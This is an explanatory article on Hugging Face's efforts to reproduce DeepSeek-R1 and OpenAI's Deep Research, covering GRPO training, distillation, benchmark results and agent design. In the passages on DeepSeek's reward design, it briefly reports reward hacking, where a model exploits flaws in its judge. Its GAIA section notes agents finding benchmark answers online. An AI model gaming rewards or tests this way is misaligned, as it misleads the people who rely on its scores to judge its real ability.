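# Hugging Face's Open-R1 and Open Deep Research, and Clément Delangue's case for open reproduction

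## January 2025: what DeepSeek released and what it withheld

Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing AI models and datasets, tried to rebuild leading AI systems in public through two projects, Open-R1 and Open Deep Research. It began Open-R1 in the last week of January 2025 to rebuild DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had just put the model online for anyone to download but had withheld its training data and code. Open Deep Research followed in the first days of February, when a few Hugging Face engineers gave themselves 24 hours to copy Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

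Open-R1 drew much of its attention because of its timing. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and seemed to have cost very little, and investors around the world sold technology shares, as CTV News recalled later that year. How long any laboratory could expect to keep a lead depended partly on whether outsiders could rebuild such a system, and how fast. By mid-May 2025 the Open-R1 code had more than 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms (2025), an index of open-source software. Stars, a kind of public bookmark, measure interest in the code but not whether it works.

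Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, founded the company in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, and has become one of the better-known advocates of open AI. Hugging Face researchers Leandro von Werra and Lewis Tunstall led Open-R1 with the engineer Elie Bakouch. Wolf, the chief science officer, worked on Open Deep Research with Aymeric Roucher, who ran the company's work on agents. Agents are software that lets a language model use tools and work in steps.

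Both targets depend on reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Meyer (2025), in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*, traces these models back to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. o1 solved markedly more problems in mathematics, programming and logic by spending more computation on each answer. OpenAI did not publish how it trained the model.

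DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described one way to build a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. On AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported a pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs) of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is much less than one problem. o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions, 75.7% to 71.5%, and led by a wider margin on factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

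### R1-Zero and GRPO

The recipe starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that has had general training on text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek's first experiment on this base, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model received a problem and a short template that required its working before the answer, and it produced several attempts. A program scored each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known answer for mathematics, or by running test cases for code. Attempts that put their working between the right markers earned an extra reward. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network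 as the judge because it had found that a model may learn to exploit the judge's flaws during long training runs, a problem known as reward hacking.

To turn scores into training, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and measures each against the others:

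$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58.

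Anyone trying to repeat the training needs problems that the model solves some of the time, because if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem doesn't push the model in either direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight each problem gets. If only one attempt in eight were correct, it would score about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect as a bias towards problems that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

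The advantage then goes into the quantity that training tries to maximise, which for a single attempt is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

where $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clipping limit ε stops one batch from moving the model too far. Once a good attempt has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing, and the same holds in reverse for a bad attempt. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of itself, and β is the price of that drift. A third number, μ, appears in the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* and sets how many updates the trainer makes on one batch of attempts before sampling new ones. Reusing a batch saves computation, but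 the attempts go stale as the model changes.

R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version of the report, published in *Nature* in September 2025, put the final figure at 77.9%. R1-Zero's attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often went back to check or revise an earlier step. DeepSeek presented the growth as something the model developed without outside adjustment, but Guo and colleagues disclosed that DeepSeek had doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200 of 10,400, which caused both length and accuracy to jump.

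### From R1-Zero to R1 and the distilled models

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and often mixed languages. To get a model fit for general use, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek began with a "cold start," fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable worked examples. Many began as R1-Zero's output, which DeepSeek filtered for correct answers and then had people and V3 rewrite. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly reduced the model's accuracy, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

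In the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model answer a large set of problems several times each. It kept only the correct answers and discarded any whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000. The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, in which trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the automatic checks. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

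Guo and colleagues published scores for the model after each stage:

| Model | Last training step | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
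| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

With its full training pipeline, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on competition mathematics. The cold start alone lowered the score, and later stages had to recover the loss. The gain on coding contests was larger, but the extra stages mostly made the model better at following instructions and giving answers people like.

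DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples for distillation, or fine-tuning a smaller model on text written by a stronger one. It trained six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 and the 32-billion version 72.6%. For comparison, DeepSeek put a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0%. For a small model, distillation worked far better than large-scale reinforcement learning and took much less computing power. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

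### Open weights, not open source

DeepSeek published the technical report and the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models. It released R1 under the MIT License, which is permissive and allows commercial use. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) lists both the model's weights and its outputs as free for researchers to use. Anyone could therefore run R1, modify it, or collect its reasoning traces (the written working for each problem) to train another model.

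DeepSeek did not release its datasets or training code. Its January report gave the GRPO formula but no values for ε and β. In TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025), Bakouch complained that there was "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models available". Hugging Face's launch post, *Open-R1*, listed three things outsiders could not learn from the release: how DeepSeek had chosen its reasoning data, which training settings work best for models of different families and sizes, and how results trade off against computation and data.

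Anyone can download and use an open-weights model, but a fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can repeat the training. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, rated DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights', not open source". They ranked them slightly ahead of Meta's Llama and well behind OLMo, a fully open family from the American institute Ai2. (They also said the weights were under a custom licence, which is wrong for R1.) Their stronger point was that, without the code and data, nobody outside DeepSeek could check its account of its own training or settle OpenAI's allegation that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

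The widely repeated cost of about $5.5 million also caused confusion, because it is for V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which makes $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this excludes earlier research and trial experiments, so the figure covers one successful run but not the work of finding out what to run. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later OLMo model, calls a single dollar figure unrepresentative and reports elapsed time instead. It adds that repeated testing between stages has a cost that pretraining hours don't include.

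The Nature paper filled several of the gaps. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, at $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. In the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek divided the $294,000 into $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. The breakdown does not list preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

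Guo and colleagues also gave the missing settings. β was 0.001, whereas DeepSeek had used 0.04 in its earlier mathematics work. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so an attempt could become eleven times as likely before the upper limit applied, and the lower limit never applied. Anyone who assumed the usual PPO value of around 0.2 in January would have been off by a factor of about fifty. The paper calls ε crucial because too low a value weakens the model and too high a value makes training unstable.

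DeepSeek disclosed less about its data. It now described its collections in some detail, including 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 science questions for reinforcement learning, and the average length of its 800,000 fine-tuning examples (about 5,400 tokens), but it released only samples. Guo and colleagues did not list training code among the things they were releasing. Peer review answered one of Blankvoort and Dingemanse's objections. Even so, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the paper, thought it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

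### Open-R1's plan

None of those later details existed when Hugging Face started. Its aim was to reconstruct the missing data and training code from the January report, test DeepSeek's claims along the way, and publish everything, failures included. To a reader who commented under the launch post, Hugging Face replied that the post introduced a project and did not claim to have reproduced R1 yet. The plan, which also stands in the project's code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), had three steps:

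1. Replicate the distilled models, by collecting a high-quality set of reasoning traces from R1 and fine-tuning smaller models on it.
2. Replicate the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably mean assembling new, large datasets for mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Show that multi-stage training can take a base model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a finished reasoning model.

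The steps differ greatly in difficulty. Hugging Face could use R1 as the teacher for the first, and it marked that step complete in May 2025. The second is harder because it needs a lot of computation and problems with checkable answers at the right level of difficulty for the model in training. R1-Zero occupied 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. The third depends on getting both kinds of training to work in sequence. The plan did not include rebuilding V3, the most expensive part of the original, so even a completed Open-R1 would start from a base model that someone else had trained.

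## January 2025 to June 2026: how far Open-R1 got

Hugging Face completed the first of Open-R1's three steps, reproducing DeepSeek's distilled models, for one model size. It published tools, datasets and a log of experiments for the second step, pure reinforcement learning, but no model that reached the goal. It announced no results for the third step.

The team began by checking DeepSeek's published scores. In its first update, in early February 2025, Hugging Face reported results within about three points of DeepSeek's for all six distilled models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The scores matched less closely in a later comparison on AIME 2024, where four of the six models scored below DeepSeek's figures, including the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.0% against a reported 70.0%. Hugging Face thought the likely cause was the number of attempts per question, which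 DeepSeek had not specified for each test.

Running R1 itself took a week of trial and error. The model fits on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, but its long answers filled the chips' memory, so it could work on only eight problems at once. With 32 chips, it could work on 32 problems at once. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens, and some ran past 20,000.

### Mathematics: 800,000 traces

On 10 February Hugging Face released OpenR1-Math-220k. To build it, Hugging Face had R1 attempt 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, a public collection, most of them twice, which produced 800,000 reasoning traces. Each attempt had a limit of 16,000 tokens.

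One H100 produced 15 solutions an hour at first, and 25 after the team tried different serving software. At those rates, the whole job needed 32,000 to 53,000 chip-hours, or roughly three to four days on the 512 chips Hugging Face used. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $64,000 to $107,000. DeepSeek later said that creating its fine-tuning data cost only $10,000. The two jobs were not identical, but the gap suggests that DeepSeek could run R1 far more cheaply than outsiders could in those first weeks.

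Hugging Face then kept the problems for which R1 had found the right answer at least once. Its program Math-Verify reads the final answer as a mathematical expression and compares it with the reference answer, and 55% of the problems passed. Some reference answers were missing or in a form the program could not read, so Meta's Llama-3.3-70B judged a portion of the rejects and recovered 28,000 problems. The final dataset has about 220,000. (A reader pointed out that 55% of 400,000 is already 220,000, and Hugging Face's reply, that it had used Llama on only one part of the data, did not quite settle the sum.)

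A month later Hugging Face tested how much this filtering mattered. It trained models on a random 200,000 samples and on more strictly filtered subsets, the smallest of which had 71,200. After 40 training steps, the model trained on the strictest subset scored 72% on MATH-500, against 61% for the one trained on the random sample, but the gap shrank as training went on. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a separate effort to build open reasoning data, tried numerous ways of filtering answers and found that none helped significantly. A model that learns by imitation can evidently do well even when many of the answers in its training data are wrong. Checking answers matters more in reinforcement learning, because the check supplies the reward.

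Hugging Face wrote that a model trained on the dataset could "match" DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Its model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 91.6% for DeepSeek's. Both scored 40% on AIME 2025, but only the first 15 problems had been released, so each model had solved six. On AIME 2024, Hugging Face's model solved 11 problems (36.7%) and DeepSeek's solved 13 (43.3%).

A difference of two problems in 30 is within sampling noise. A single run has a standard error of up to nine points for a model that solves about 40% of the problems. The score for DeepSeek's model also varied, from 43.3% here to 50.8% when Hugging Face later averaged 64 attempts per problem and 55.5% in DeepSeek's own report. So the February result is compatible with a match, but the test was too small to establish one.

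Open-R1 had two other weaknesses. Hugging Face started from a version of the Qwen mathematics model already trained to follow instructions, while DeepSeek had started from the base model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replication attempts, relays another team's warning that some MATH-500 test problems had leaked into several open datasets, including Open-R1's.

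### Code: a student that beat its teacher

In March Hugging Face turned to competitive programming. Its CodeForces-CoTs dataset contains close to 100,000 R1 solutions, in C++ and Python, to about 10,000 problems from the contest site CodeForces. The team fine-tuned two Qwen coding models on the C++ solutions and called them OlympicCoder-7B and OlympicCoder-32B.

To test them, it built a benchmark from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary school students. Each problem has several subtasks, some much easier than the full problem, and a program earns a subtask's points only if it passes all of that subtask's tests within the time limit. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, but Hugging Face had each model write 50 per subtask, so it had to choose which to submit. It cycled through the subtasks from last to first, submitting one program at a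 time and skipping subtasks that an earlier submission had solved. For each subtask, it submitted the programs with the longest reasoning first.

None of the more than 40 models tested reached a medal, which requires finishing in the top half of contestants, though OpenAI's o1 came very close to bronze. OlympicCoder-32B scored higher than R1, the model used to generate its training data. Hugging Face did not explain why, but OlympicCoder began as a specialist coding model and was then trained on the contest solutions ten times over, whereas R1 is a general-purpose model. The result also rests on one contest and one method of choosing submissions, and Hugging Face acknowledged that this method may penalise models that do not reason at length.

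Some training lessons were less expected. To save time, trainers often pack several examples into one fixed-length block, which Zhang and colleagues describe as usual practice. With packing, Open-R1's coding model solved almost none of the recent programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The team suspected that packing had split long traces across blocks, separating questions from their answers. Showing R1 the contest organisers' explanation of a problem before it wrote a solution didn't improve the training data.

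The most important finding for anyone planning reinforcement learning was that public datasets of CodeForces problems contain only short, easy tests, because the site displays only about the first 500 characters of each test case. Hugging Face took seven R1 solutions that had passed every public test and submitted them to CodeForces, where all seven failed the full set. Seven solutions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a training run scored on public tests can reward wrong programs, and that many datasets described as "verifiable" are only partly so. The project later generated and released extra, harder tests.

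### Step 1, completed in May 2025

On 26 May 2025 Hugging Face announced that step 1 was complete. It released Mixture-of-Thoughts, 350,000 checked R1 traces in mathematics, code and science, and OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained on them. This time Hugging Face started from the same base model as DeepSeek and averaged results over many more attempts, with 64 per problem on AIME 2024.

Guha and colleagues tested the same two models independently. They had a rival model to promote, but no stake in which of these two scored higher. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the version of their paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, gives the same scores. The table shows their results beside Hugging Face's in-house results. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

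| Benchmark | Open-R1's 7B, in-house | DeepSeek's 7B, in-house | Open-R1's 7B, independent | DeepSeek's 7B, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | – | – | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | – | – | 30.7 | 34.5 |
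| Average of 12 benchmarks | – | – | 47.2 | 42.9 |

In the in-house tests, Open-R1's model was slightly ahead on three benchmarks and 4.5 points behind on MATH-500, or about 22 problems in 500. The MATH-500 gap is larger than run-to-run noise would normally produce, but the independent test showed no gap, so the difference may depend on how the tester set up the benchmark.

Open-R1's model leads DeepSeek's by 4.3 points in the independent average, partly because of one odd score. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1% and Hugging Face consistently found more than 50%. Using DeepSeek's figure raises its model's average to 44.2 and cuts Open-R1's lead to three points. Open-R1's model was clearly weaker on both LiveCodeBench sets and stronger on two other coding benchmarks. Overall, the two models are about equal, as they should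 be in a replication.

Hugging Face replicated one of DeepSeek's six distilled models, using fewer than half as many examples as DeepSeek's 800,000. But it left out the writing and general-knowledge examples that made up a quarter of DeepSeek's set.

### Step 2: rewards rose and test scores fell

Hugging Face first had to build software for reinforcement learning. Within days of starting Open-R1, it had added the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to TRL, its widely used library for training language models. In March it added weights for combining several rewards and an option to train on each batch of attempts more than once (μ in the GRPO algorithm), for which it recommended two to four rounds. Open-R1's own code gained a reward that runs a model's programs in an isolated environment and counts the tests they pass.

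Lewis Tunstall, writing as lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, kept a public logbook of the training runs. He aimed to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen experiment rather than the far larger R1-Zero, and began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

On 1 April 2025 he reported a serious bug. The reward program could not read reference answers in plain text, such as "6", and it gave the model full marks whenever it failed to read one. Every attempt at such a problem earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing about accuracy from those problems, and the average reward was too high.

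With the bug fixed, runs on GRPO's default settings still broke down midway, as the model's answers grew longer and longer until they hit the limit. Several changes helped:

- Setting β to 0, which removes the drift penalty, made training more stable. Tunstall had expected the opposite.
- Masking cut-off answers, so that an attempt which ran out of space had no effect on the model, helped even more. He came to regard this as essential.
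- Giving the reward for correct formatting only a quarter to a half of the weight of the accuracy reward prevented another source of instability.

Reusing batches was riskier than the March advice implied. Four rounds on each batch made training about 1.5 times faster, but around a tenth of the answers hit the length limit and the model wrote gibberish on some problems. One solution, to a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, began sensibly but ended in a long string of hyphenated words.

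A worse problem was that test scores could fall even when training ran smoothly. In a run on about 20,000 problems, the reward on those problems kept climbing, while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 improved for a time and then fell. Tunstall thought the training problems were either too easy or too unlike the tests, and found some support for both ideas. Removing the easiest problems reduced the decline, and when the model trained on a set written specifically for competition mathematics, reward and test scores rose together. He posted these results on 11 April 2025 in the logbook's last entry, with one run still going.

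Hugging Face therefore released mostly supporting materials for step 2: the GRPO tools, code for scoring programs, cleaned problem sets sorted by difficulty, and example settings for small models. In early May 2026 the project page still described Open-R1 as a work in progress, although its latest news item, the announcement of step 1, was nearly a year old. The page listed no model that equalled DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result and nothing for step 3. The public record supports critics who observed in June 2026 that the project had stopped at the first of three steps and that its code still contained a promise to add a proper checker for program output.

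Open-R1's data has stayed in wider use than its models. In May 2026, the page for Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) collection showed about 15,100 downloads for the main dataset and 71 for the model trained on it.

### Who went further in the open

Other groups had been working on the same problem from the start, some of them with Open-R1's data. The cheapest attempt was TinyZero, which applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter base model for less than $30. The model then began to check its own work, which demonstrated the mechanism at small scale. But training may have amplified an existing behavior, since researchers at Sea AI Lab found that base models would already reflect on their answers if prompted.

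Others worked on distillation. The s1 project fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 chosen questions. A version trained on traces from R1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, well short of the 72.6% that DeepSeek's model of the same size had reached with 800,000 examples. Guha and colleagues closed that gap with a dataset of a million examples, 600,000 of them from OpenR1-Math. They describe the resulting OpenThinker2-32B as the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's. After more than 1,000 further experiments, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.3 on the 12 benchmarks above, eight points more than Open-R1's. They had also switched the teacher model from R1 to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which scored lower on the tests but produced better training data.

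Two groups passed step 2's target in March 2025, before Tunstall's logbook began. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used and reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47.0%. More than half of their 129,000 problems came from OpenR1-Math-220k, and they checked answers with Math-Verify. They used the older PPO method instead of GRPO, rewarded only correct answers and dropped the drift penalty. They needed a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, although steps can differ in size, and each of theirs used 8,192 attempts. They published the code, data and weights.

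*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives more detail on what DeepSeek had left out. Plain GRPO on the same base model reached only 30%, and the paper suggests that DeepSeek's report lacked critical details. The team then added its changes one at a time. Masking cut-off answers raised the score to 36%, and raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 brought it to 38%. A graded penalty for overlong answers and equal weight for every token brought it to 42%. The largest gain, to 50%, came from discarding problems that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. ByteDance also rewrote its 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number, which makes the kind of misreading that had affected Open-R1 unlikely. This was the problem set that worked for Tunstall in April.

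Both results share a weakness, because Alibaba has not disclosed the training data for its Qwen base models. *Olmo 3* warns that such data may include the test questions, and cites studies in which meaningless rewards improved a model's scores as much as correct ones. Ai2 therefore used reinforcement learning to train a set of 7-billion-parameter models from its own base model, whose training data is public. It first removed problems that overlapped with that data.

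Ai2 also built a reasoning model from the first stage of training, which Open-R1 had never planned to do, and published the data, code and intermediate versions for each stage. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in December 2025, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, against 70.3% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model in the same tests and 80.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which has open weights only. It was weaker on science, scoring 57.5% on GPQA against 61.8% for DeepSeek's model and 67.3% for Alibaba's. An earlier version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. The base model took 47 of those days.

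Ai2 called it the strongest fully open reasoning model at the time. The nearest competitor in Ai2's tests, K2-V2, has more than twice as many parameters and scored 78.4% on AIME 2024. By June 2026 Nvidia's Nemotron models were generally stronger than either, but Nvidia had published only part of their training data.

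## February 2025: copying OpenAI's Deep Research agent in 24 hours

Open-R1 was about a week old when Hugging Face started reproducing a second system. OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month. Given a request such as a comparison of streaming services, the agent searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. Google had released a product of the same name two months earlier, but Gulati (2025), in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*, recalls no significant attempts to copy it.

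OpenAI wrote in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the agent ran on a version of its not-yet-released o3 reasoning model optimised for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning on hard tasks that required a browser and Python, and it learned to plan a search, carry it out over many steps and backtrack when a line of inquiry failed. OpenAI did not publish the tasks, the model or the software around it.

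Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes OpenAI's Deep Research as a language model plus an agent framework, the layer that turns the model into an agent. Good open models already existed, so Hugging Face set out to supply the framework. OpenAI put much more emphasis on training. One of the product's two leads, Isa Fulford or Josh Tobin, told Sequoia Capital a few weeks later that optimising directly for the desired outcome works much better than trying to "glue together models" that nobody trained for the task. Open Deep Research took the latter approach.

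### Two agents and borrowed tools

Hugging Face built the agent with smolagents, its own open library. Gulati's walk-through of the code shows a manager agent that receives the question, writes a plan and works for up to 12 steps, reviewing the plan every four. The manager cannot browse, so it sends requests in full sentences to a second agent that can search Google, open a page, scroll, find a word and look up archived copies. This search agent can take up to 20 steps and can ask for clarification. Both agents can use a file reader that turns PDFs and other documents into text.

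Hugging Face took the browser and the file reader, almost unchanged, from Microsoft Research's Magentic-One system. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a lead agent that plans and delegates to other agents, which browse, handle files, and write or run code, so Hugging Face's division of labour wasn't new either.

Both OpenAI and Hugging Face reported results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that people find conceptually simple but that require search, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions for *GAIA* and withheld the answers to 300 of them. People got 92% right, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face co-authored the benchmark.

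One of the harder questions concerns a 2008 painting, "Embroidery from Uzbekistan". It asks which of the fruits in the painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of a certain ocean liner, and identifies the ship only as a later floating prop for the film *The Last Voyage*. An agent has to:

1. Find the painting and name each fruit and its position. A text browser cannot do this, so the agent needs a separate tool for images. A user's summary of the code in *Open Deep Research* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, lists one.
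2. Work out which ship appeared in the film.
3. Find that ship's menu for the right month, which it cannot start on until it knows the ship.
4. Keep the fruits that are on both lists, sort them clockwise from the 12 o'clock position, and write them in the plural with commas between them.

In Hugging Face's design, the search agent would look for the ship and the menu, and the manager agent could do the final sorting in a few lines of Python. GAIA gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so an agent that got each of the four steps right 90% of the time would answer only about 66% of such questions correctly.

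Gulati asked the agent an easier question, about where in the United States the fish from *Finding Nemo* had been found as a non-native species. Using OpenAI's small o3-mini model, the agent identified the right zip code in 2 minutes 24 seconds, for about 6 cents.

### Actions written as code

Most agents call a tool by writing its name and inputs in a block of JSON, a structured text format. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes the next block. A code agent instead writes a short program, which can call a tool in a loop, store the results, pass them to another tool and use them to determine the next step before the model has to write again. Hugging Face gave the example of four parallel sequences of five actions each, which would take 20 blocks of JSON but one program. Another advantage of using code is that models have seen a great deal of it in training.

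The evidence that agents need fewer steps with code than with JSON comes from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues gave 17 models 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with a limit of 10 turns. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 52.4% with JSON, and took 5.5 turns instead of 7.6. Hugging Face cited the paper as showing 30% fewer steps "on average", but Wang and colleagues wrote "up to" 30%. Averaged over all 17 models, their figures give a saving of about 5%, partly because the weaker models ran into the turn limit in either format. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* then reported the 30% as a saving in Hugging Face's own system.

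In Hugging Face's own comparison of accuracy, its agent scored 55.15% on GAIA when it wrote code, and the same setup averaged 33% when it wrote JSON. Hugging Face concluded that writing code accounted for most of its agent's improvement over Magentic-One. But 33% is well below the roughly 46% that Magentic-One had scored with the same browser and file reader, so the JSON version was probably a weak example of its kind. In the code that Gulati examined, only the manager agent wrote programs, and the search agent used ordinary tool calls.

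Running model-written code is also risky. Aymeric Roucher, posting on Hacker News as m-ric, said Hugging Face had restricted what the code could do, but that running it on one's own machine would "never be 100% safe". The team was adding an option to run it remotely.

### 55% against 67%

Hugging Face reported its score of 55.15% on GAIA's validation set, the questions whose answers are public. The set has 165 questions, according to *GAIA Benchmark*, a results page run by researchers at Princeton, so the score equals 91 correct answers. OpenAI had reported 67.36%, averaged over single attempts, which is about 20 more correct answers. The gap is too wide to be explained by chance. OpenAI's table also includes an earlier system at 63.64%, so Hugging Face trailed the previous best entry as well. Hugging Face claimed the best result with an open framework.

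Open Deep Research scored 55% on the benchmark to OpenAI's 67%, a gap that some of the press missed. Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* that the project had "already matched the benchmark performance" of OpenAI's product. Roucher called the project's score "not far" from OpenAI's and "not there yet", and thought browsing was the main thing to improve. The agent read web pages as text, so it lost their layout and images and could not operate a page as a person would. Hugging Face said full parity would need a browser that a model could see and control.

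An agent with a search engine may also find the answers to a public validation set online. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites during its test. Hugging Face mentioned no such precaution in its post, though it did point out that nobody knew how OpenAI's agent would do on the questions with withheld answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases on another benchmark, AssistantBench, in which agents found the correct answer in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper.

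The public demo worked badly for several people. Two of them waited in long queues, about an hour in one case, and then got an error because the agent had sent the model too much text. The limit was 128,000 tokens, and the failed requests contained 419,624 and 709,582. An agent that keeps the full text of every web page it reads will eventually exceed such a limit. Other users could not get the code to run on their own computers. Roucher said it was not a production app.

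### Whose model was it?

The 55.15% result depended on o1, a closed OpenAI model, so anyone who wanted that score still had to pay OpenAI, even though Hugging Face had opened the framework. The project also had no counterpart to the o3 model that OpenAI had trained for browsing. On Hacker News, the commenter swyx argued that the missing part was long-range planning learned through reinforcement learning, which was not openly available "even with deepseek".

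Roucher answered that the model is replaceable. Tangermann's *Researchers Replicate OpenAI's Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours* relays Roucher's comment that o1 had "worked well" and that Open-R1 might soon do better. He was right about the software, since smolagents accepts almost any model, open or closed. But Open-R1 never produced a model close to o1's level, and existing open models scored much lower.

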